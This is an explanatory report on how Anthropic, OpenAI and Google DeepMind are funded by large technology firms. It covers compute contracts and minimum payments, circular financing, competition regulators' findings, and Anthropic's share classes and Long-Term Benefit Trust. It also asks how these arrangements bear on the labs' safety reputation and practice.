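# Investors, big technology firms and AI safety: what a safety reputation is worth, and what funding does to safety practice

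## Frontier labs, their backers and the meaning of a safety reputation

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their work costs more than most young companies could ever earn, and much of the money has come from a few large technology firms, chiefly Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also rent computers to the labs. The labs promise the public that they will build AI safely, which means preventing harm from people who misuse a model and from models that act against their makers' intentions. Outside funding can make that promise harder to keep, because a backer who wants a return may prefer an early release to a long round of tests. But keeping the promise can also benefit backers if customers and officials favour a lab they trust.

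### What a lab sells and who pays for it

Frontier labs sell access to their models. Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Businesses build the models into their own software and mostly pay by the token, a fragment of text used to measure usage. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. An S-1 is the prospectus a company must file with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

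Two kinds of expense offset that income, both mostly for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that AI models depend on. Running a model costs a little each time someone uses it. Training one means passing huge amounts of text through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, after a long run of experiments that may lead nowhere. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in those six months, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models. For each dollar of sales, it therefore spent about 15 cents on serving customers and another 60 cents on models it had yet to sell. It could hardly skip the second expense, because many of its customers can leave for a better model with little or no notice.

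Labs must pay to train a model before it earns anything, and they use outside money to cover the gap. Some of it comes from financial investors, who seek only a return on their shares. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists venture funds such as Spark Capital and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers, along with the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (though a state's fund may have political aims as well). Members of the public joined them in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

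Strategic investors are shareholders that also sell to the lab, buy from it or compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do all of these with Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff call circular spending, in which a cloud provider (a firm that rents out compute) buys a share of the lab and the lab commits to spending a large part of that money on the provider's services. The provider may also gain a good deal of information. The FTC reported that one provider likened what it received to a "crystal ball" that showed years ahead how much computing AI would need and what kind.

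The two kinds of investor can have different interests in a lab's safety. A pension fund that owns shares in a lab gains or loses with the share price. A strategic investor such as a cloud provider also has its own business to consider. If the lab delays a model for further testing, the provider may lose cloud sales, or it may gain time for a competing model of its own. If the provider resells the lab's models, a scandal at the lab also threatens the provider's reputation. A strategic investor could therefore have stronger or weaker reasons than a fund to care about the lab's safety, and the size of its shareholding does not show which.

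Lenders get less attention, partly because many are the same firms. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found that Anthropic's prospectus lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom and smaller amounts from Google and Amazon. Amazon has also held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A pure lender gets no more than the agreed repayment however well the lab does. It has equal reason to fear an accident that ruins the lab and a long safety pause that stops the lab's income.

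A lab's need for its backers also changes over time. Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, and had just reported its first operating profit. It had also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

### How three labs came to need outside money

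DeepMind, a British start-up, sold itself to Google. Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price, and press reports put it at between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Google was now DeepMind's owner and only backer, so DeepMind no longer had to persuade outside investors of anything.

OpenAI's founders set out to avoid that outcome. They started a nonprofit at the end of 2015 to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) set those words beside the company's later deal with Microsoft. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Early in 2017 the founders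 tried to estimate how much computing their goal would take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Talks about a for-profit company broke down because Musk wanted to control it, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI published this history while Musk was suing it, and chose which emails to include. But the two sides agreed on the cost, with Musk writing in December 2018, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

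In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could receive a share of future profits up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times the sum invested. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

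Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the company's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as preferred partner. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the investment petty cash beside what the company would need. Within five years OpenAI had a product after all, and hundreds of millions of people used it.

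Anthropic's founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, came from OpenAI. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) guesses that Microsoft's funding of OpenAI may have been part of their reason for leaving. Their first backers were mostly wealthy individuals. In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" into AI systems that people can steer and interpret, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The company expected to focus on research for the time being (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, when Anthropic had about 40 staff.

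Large technology firms then began to invest in Anthropic. Google put in $300 million at the end of 2022 for an estimated 10% of the company, which the press missed at the time (Fortune, 2023). Google also became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", but held that status for less than a year, according to Meyer (2023) in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*. In 2023 a partner at Spark Capital, a financial investor, joined Anthropic's board in connection with its third funding round. In September of that year Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, about thirty times what Anthropic had raised in its first round 28 months earlier.

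Under that agreement, Amazon became the main cloud provider for Anthropic's most important work, "including safety research and future foundation model development", and gained the right to offer future Claude models to its own cloud customers. Anthropic said that its governance had not changed and that a body of independent trustees would continue to guide the company. It also said it wanted the deal because training the best models takes a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to work on safety, but their company had reached much the same conclusion about money as OpenAI had in 2017.

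### Reputation and practice

A lab's safety reputation is what customers, investors, officials and recruits believe about how carefully it works. Its safety practice is what it does to prevent harm, including testing, safeguards, staffing, disclosure, delays and limits on use. The two overlap, since publishing a worrying test result is safety work that also earns a lab credit, but a lab's reputation can be better or worse than its practice warrants.

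When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board, an early example of a safety credential that outsiders could not check. Senior people at DeepMind later cited the board as one way the company was trying to "lead the way". But three years after the sale, DeepMind refused to name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had ever met, according to a Guardian report on the website of the Oxford Martin School. The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders could not know.

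The opposite case is harder to document because it leaves little trace. Suppose a lab finds during testing that its new model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen, spends six weeks fixing the fault, and releases the model without mentioning the delay. The lab has made the model safer without improving its own reputation, which may even suffer if customers conclude that the lab is slow.

A lab's reputation also varies by audience. Recruits who worry about AI may want to hear that a lab would give up revenue for safety, but shareholders may not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business. This is one critic's interpretation, but if it is right, a lab could understate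 its safety practice to investors as easily as it could overstate it to the public.

The distinction between a safety reputation and safety practice matters because they benefit different people. Backers can profit from a lab's good reputation even if its safety practice is weak, at least until something goes wrong, but only the practice protects the people a model might harm.

### Customers, everyday users and everyone else

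Among the people with an interest in a lab's conduct, paying customers, mostly businesses, have the most influence because they can take their money elsewhere. They want a model that works reliably, keeps their data confidential and does not embarrass them in front of their own clients.

Everyday users are people who talk to a free or cheap chatbot, or who use a model inside a product that someone else, such as an employer, chose for them. They far outnumber paying businesses. But a person who pays nothing takes away no revenue by leaving, and few individuals can judge whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice or encourages an unhealthy attachment.

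People who never use the product can suffer from it too, for instance if criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers. Economists call such a harm an externality. It falls on people outside the transaction, so the price does not include it. US company law gives these people's interests limited weight at Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty on its cover.

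Different safeguards benefit different groups. A filter that blocks detailed questions about toxic chemicals protects the public but wastes the time of a chemist at a drug company that is a paying customer. Stronger protection for business data is worth a lot to that company and does nothing for the public. Evidence that customers reward "safety" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of safety they had in mind.

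### Four questions

Whether outside money helps or harms safety breaks down into four narrower questions:

1. Do backers gain when people regard a lab as safe?
2. Can backers influence what the lab does about safety?
3. Have they in fact done so?
4. Did users benefit, or anyone else?

A backer can profit from a lab's safety reputation without making the lab safer. Amazon might earn more if Anthropic is trusted, but have no way to make it more careful. Anthropic's non-voting shares, for example, belong mainly to its strategic partners, although a supplier of scarce chips hardly needs a vote to have influence. A backer with influence may never use it, or may use it to speed up a release. And when a lab tightens its safeguards under pressure from investors, the changes may protect only its largest customers.

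There are too few frontier labs for statistics to help much. The labs differ in age, leadership, products and ownership, so a difference in safety practice between two of them could have many causes. They also share backers. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon have backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is hardly any lab without big-technology money to compare with the rest.

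The contracts would help, but outsiders see only parts of them. The FTC had the legal power to demand documents from the five companies it studied, but its staff had to combine or anonymise what they published to protect commercial secrets. Readers learn that some cloud providers hold rights of consultation, control or exclusivity over some labs, but not always which ones. The companies' answers also stopped in September 2024, before most of the largest deals.

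Motives are the hardest thing to establish, because a single decision often serves several. Amazon's 2023 agreement funded computing that Anthropic could use both to study the dangers of AI and to build stronger models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the $4 billion went to each. A lab may delay a release because of worrying test results, a shortage of chips or an unfinished product, and it has every reason to cite the test results. Internal emails or sworn testimony can sometimes distinguish the motives, but these usually become public only after a lawsuit or an open quarrel, so they over-represent cases where relations had already broken down.

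## Company filings and contracts: how far labs depend on outside money and compute

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the terms of labs' contracts with their suppliers mainly from press releases and leaks. Anthropic's prospectus came with copies of many of its supplier contracts, so outsiders can now quantify its dependence on other firms. The public record on OpenAI still consists mostly of announcements and press reports.

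### OpenAI's investors and guarantor

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the company's value before the new money at $730 billion. Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) gives March figures of $122 billion raised and a valuation of $852 billion. Since $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion, the $122 billion is probably the final size of the February round, including $12 billion added after the announcement.

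Amazon started with a $15 billion investment in OpenAI and promised another $35 billion under preset conditions, the newspaper The Republic reported. Those conditions include an eventual stock market listing or technical progress, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, the $110B deal*.

Nvidia's investment came with a supply deal. OpenAI secured 3 gigawatts of capacity for running models and 2 gigawatts for training them on Nvidia's systems (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling*). A gigawatt here measures the electricity that a group of data centres can draw. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that building and equipping one gigawatt costs $50 billion or more, so five would cost at least $250 billion. Because chips account for much of that cost, Nvidia could expect to sell far more than it invested.

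Parekh reports that OpenAI forecasts spending roughly $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year. OpenAI can cut that forecast, but part of it reflects contracts it has signed. In October 2025, for example, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to the accounts analysed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft already received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving its customers and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs.

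In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data-centre campus in Ohio from SoftBank's energy subsidiary. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, and that the guarantee would let lenders judge Nvidia's finances instead.

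Nvidia cut its proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center to under $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, and the deal it signed in August had a limit of $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, points out that Nvidia guaranteed the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor pays the difference if the property is later worth less than an agreed sum. In return, Nvidia became the site's only chip supplier, as Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*. By 25 October Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, and its exposure grows only as construction proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The $105 billion is therefore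 the most Nvidia could lose on the project, and OpenAI has not received it as funding.

### What Anthropic has received and what it owes

Amazon's accounts list $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement, adding to its earlier investments, and Amazon bought $5 billion of the same shares a month later. Zinner (2026) found in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the contracts limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its limit. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

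Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers much more than these investors have put in. The largest contracts are shown below, with figures from Zinner and from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
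| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for Google-designed chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

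The three cloud contracts require Anthropic to pay the minimum however little computing it uses. If it spends less than that with Google or Amazon, it owes them the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Only the supplier's failure releases Anthropic from the commitment, so on these terms it would still have to pay if demand fell or if it withdrew a model for safety reasons.

SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the rival Grok models. In May 2026, Anthropic's computing contract was worth nearly $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October its maximum value had almost tripled, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. Either side can end the contract by giving notice, which puts less of Anthropic's money at risk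 but more of its computing capacity. A passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that the company also uses its data centres for its own models, and it could one day want the chips back.

Broadcom's $42 billion of potential financing for Anthropic consists of notes, which are promises to pay later. An Anthropic subsidiary can use them instead of cash to cover the quarterly rent on chips it leases from Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. If left unpaid for five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

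### Why the published totals differ

Around December 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. Within a year, reporters were publishing totals several times as large, and some totals published on the same day differed. The prospectus of 26 October left the total blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Anthropic gave its own figure a week later in an amended filing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines. Anthropic raised the figure on 10 November, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

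| Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Up to $517 billion | Deals since October 2025, added up by the news site The Information from public statements and earlier reports (Parekh) |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases in the prospectus (Kahn) |
| 26 October | Up to $567 billion | Planned compute spending, at its upper limit (Forlini) |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases (Kahn) |
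| 28 October | Roughly $800 billion | An outside reader's estimate of all compute commitments (Mowshowitz) |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total for purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo) |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The updated total for purchases and leases (EconoTimes) |

Some of the increase is new business. For example, Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. But most of the gap between $475 billion and $900 billion comes from different definitions, mainly whether the count includes leases of chips and buildings, some of which run to 2045.

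Kahn's subtotal of "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI should be read with care. It exactly equals the three cloud minimums in the October prospectus plus the SpaceXAI maximum, and Anthropic could avoid most of the SpaceXAI amount by giving notice. The payments Anthropic owes the three cloud providers regardless of use came to $276.2 billion in November, or 31% of the total at that time. However, Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips, which would bring the latest total above $1 trillion.

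### How the financing works

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares in the lab. The contract sets a repayment date, any interest and the event, often the lab's next sale of shares, that converts the debt at a set price. The lab must repay any debt that does not convert. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that did not convert because the new shares would have taken it past its 12% limit. Zinner explains that when these loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

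Convertible notes can also make a financially healthy lab report a huge loss. Suppose a $1 billion note converts at $10 a share, into 100 million shares, and the share price then rises to $50. The note is now worth $5 billion, and the lab may have to record the extra $4 billion as a loss even though it has paid out nothing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $0.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the net loss to this kind of revaluation.

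In a milestone-linked investment, the backer promises a total, pays part of it and releases the rest when the lab meets agreed conditions. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more in installments of $5 billion, each paid when the two companies reach a certain amount of computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion more through December 2030, and can defer payments if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. It blacked out the targets and many prices in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing a target.

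The publicly known conditions on labs' funding concern capacity, revenue, a stock market listing and technical progress, and none rewards safety testing. A lab that held back a model for several months could miss a revenue target and wait longer for its money, even if its backers had never asked it to hurry.

Circular financing is easiest to follow with an example. The figures here are an illustration and do not describe any real deal:

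1. A cloud provider pays $10 billion for new shares that make up 10% of a lab. The price values the whole lab at $100 billion.
2. Over the next year the lab spends $8 billion on the provider's cloud, and the provider records $8 billion of revenue.
3. Supplying the computing costs the provider $5 billion, so it records an operating profit of $3 billion.
4. Another investor then agrees to buy shares at a price that values the existing ones at $150 billion. The provider's stake is now worth $15 billion, and it records a gain of $5 billion.

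The provider reports $8 billion of profit before tax, yet it has $7 billion less cash than when it started, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $5 billion to run its data centres, and received $8 billion. The lab has used the computing and has $2 billion left. It must soon raise money again unless its own customers have begun to pay enough.

This arrangement is not necessarily improper. The lab received real computing, and the provider would have booked the same sales if the lab had paid with money from its own customers. But the arrangement concentrates risk, because if the lab failed, the provider would lose a large customer and its investment at the same time. The provider also benefits directly from anything that raises the lab's share price, which may include the lab's safety reputation. For example, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from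 its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed circular financing in a speech on 16 November 2026. He said large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips have put more than $100 billion into the shares of model developers and young cloud companies that buy from them. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports his view that these stakes are a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the recipients. The recipients eventually need paying customers to replace the suppliers' money.

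Federal Reserve governor Barr was less concerned about direct losses, since debt still plays a limited part in the AI boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital, than about how hard it has become to see who would bear the losses. He put the maximum value of AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations, such as leases, energy contracts and guarantees of resale value, at more than $3 trillion. The International Monetary Fund found 14 public deals in which AI companies obtained $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future spending in return, according to Mark (2026), in *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations*.

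### What the competition authorities found

The FTC's January 2025 staff report raised three concerns about the partnerships it studied. Some terms gave the cloud provider exclusive rights, which could keep computing or models from rivals. The partnerships also gave providers sensitive technical and business information that competitors could not get. Finally, the labs faced costs to switch providers, partly because they had promised to spend money with one provider and partly because software written for one type of chip needs work before it runs well on another. The staff described these as possible effects on competition and did not find that any company had broken the law.

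The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside its powers, because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small. Two months later it concluded that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control in British merger law. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but closed that case too in March 2025 because the influence had not grown into actual control. One reason was that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing.

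The CMA's decisions settled only whether it could investigate the partnerships, so they are weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. They do show that a supplier can influence a lab without owning most of it. The CMA's separate inquiry into cloud computing, which ended in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year, partly because of technical obstacles and fees for moving data out. Frontier labs are not typical customers, though, and have found it easier to add a supplier than to leave one. Anthropic has Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, and OpenAI has added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon to Microsoft.

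### How strong is the dependence?

Having several suppliers protects a lab against a threat from any one of them. If Amazon demanded that Anthropic release a model early, Anthropic could send more of its future work to Google or Microsoft. It also plans data centres of its own, including a $50 billion project with the company Fluidstack in Texas and New York. This protection takes time, however, because chips and electricity are scarce, and computing capacity bought at short notice is expensive. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term capacity that it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, which helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

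Anthropic's cash makes it more independent than it was in 2023. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, not counting the money from its share sale in November. Its purchase and lease commitments for the following twelve months came to $70.7 billion, and its sales were running at about $68 billion a year. By Barr's standard it has gone a long way towards replacing its suppliers' money with customers' money, though its customers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are also its suppliers.

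They have also become important sales channels. Cloud marketplaces, where cloud providers sell other companies' software alongside their own, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. A business that buys Claude this way may find it easy to switch to another model in the same marketplace. So Anthropic now needs less of its backers' cash but relies on them more to reach customers.

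Suppliers also depend on the labs. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of all the future cloud business that Amazon's customers have contracted for. If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon would have unused data centres and its shares would lose value. This gives Anthropic some bargaining power and makes it unlikely that Amazon would cut off Anthropic's computing over a minor dispute. But Anthropic is more exposed than Amazon, which could absorb the loss of its largest AI customer. Anthropic could hardly serve its own customers if it suddenly lost Amazon's computers.

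The fixed payments are harder to escape than any single supplier. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. If that includes the $70.7 billion for the first year, the remaining $381 billion falls due over three and a quarter years, an average of about $117 billion a year. That is some 70% more than Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. Even if cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts removed their full $120.5 billion, the average would still be about $80 billion a year, not including staff pay. Anthropic's savings could cover the gap for a time. After that, sales must grow or someone must provide more money. Anthropic accepts this in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

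Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the way the company decides how much computing to order. A lab has to order computing years before it knows what its customers will want. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic plans around a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, which he would expect the company to beat about nine times in ten. But he said this before Anthropic signed most of its present contracts, and a forecast of weak demand may not allow for a long halt that the company chooses itself. During such a halt, the minimum payments would continue while sales fell, which would put pressure on safety decisions even if no investor did.

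### Google DeepMind's internal funding

Google DeepMind has no such contracts with outside backers. Its parent, Alphabet, pays for its staff and computing out of a group budget funded mainly by advertising, and can also forgive its debts. The 2019 accounts of DeepMind's British company show that another company in the group cancelled £1.1 billion of debt it owed. No outside lender would do that for a financially healthy lab. In principle, Alphabet could let DeepMind delay a model for a year without missing a payment to anyone.

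DeepMind nevertheless depends entirely on Alphabet, and cannot turn to a rival cloud if Alphabet withdraws its support. Alphabet's own resources are also limited. By June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so its shareholders and lenders also expect a return on what DeepMind builds. Google has meanwhile promised a great deal of computing to Anthropic, and DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents out. No public contract shows how Alphabet's managers divide the chips or whether they attach conditions about release dates. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's obligations in some detail, but know little about the pressures on DeepMind, which seems to be the lab best protected from them.

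## Charters and shareholder rights: what power backers hold over safety decisions

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but they have no vote on who runs it. In most companies, a share gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote for the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive and oversee the largest decisions. At a frontier lab, those decisions can include when to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated voting rights from the claim on profits, in different ways.

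### Anthropic's five classes of shares

On the cover of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" and lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
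| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders' joint company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry no votes. Amazon's figure is above the 12% limit in its contract, possibly because the two percentages use different share counts. By the counts in *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea), Amazon's holding would be under 11% of a total that included options and other promised shares. Seven companies, five of which sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, bought more Class N shares alongside the listing. If a strategic investor sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally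 turn into Class A shares, which carry votes.

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

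Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven own roughly an eighth of the company and control more than half of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them keep control after they do. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies among the filed contracts that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, so the founders may keep some of the donated votes as well.

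Employees' Class E shares have a narrower purpose. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) describes a plan to give them a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses the shares.

### Who can overrule the trust

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, so the founders can decide all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four, although Zinner notes that one of these needs a further approval. Before Anthropic went public, financial investors elected one director, the Spark Capital partner Yasmin Razavi, through their voting preferred shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Going public put that seat under the founders' vote, so investors now have less formal power than when the company was private.

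The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic published its prospectus. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

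These trustees cannot block a model release themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees objected, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and their directors would then have to outvote management.

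That majority has been fragile. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as a trust-elected director. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For at least four months, he could have won a board vote against all three of the trust's directors if the other two supported him and he had no conflict of interest, though there is no sign that he did.

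The founders could try to remove the trust's powers by changing the charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board must propose such a change before shareholders vote on it, so the founders would need support from at least one trust-elected director. The pre-listing charter also required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several share classes before the trust's special share could become an ordinary one.

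A second route is for shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic said in 2023, when it announced the trust, that large enough majorities could do. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. On his reading, the founders would first have to agree among themselves, because the Class F share just follows the public vote if they are divided. They would then have to win over the holders of Class E. Amazon and Google have no part in this process, and the public, with 49.9% of the votes, cannot start it alone.

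### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest. The funding round of early 2026 would have reduced the foundation's stake to about 22% if the foundation bought no new shares. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake.

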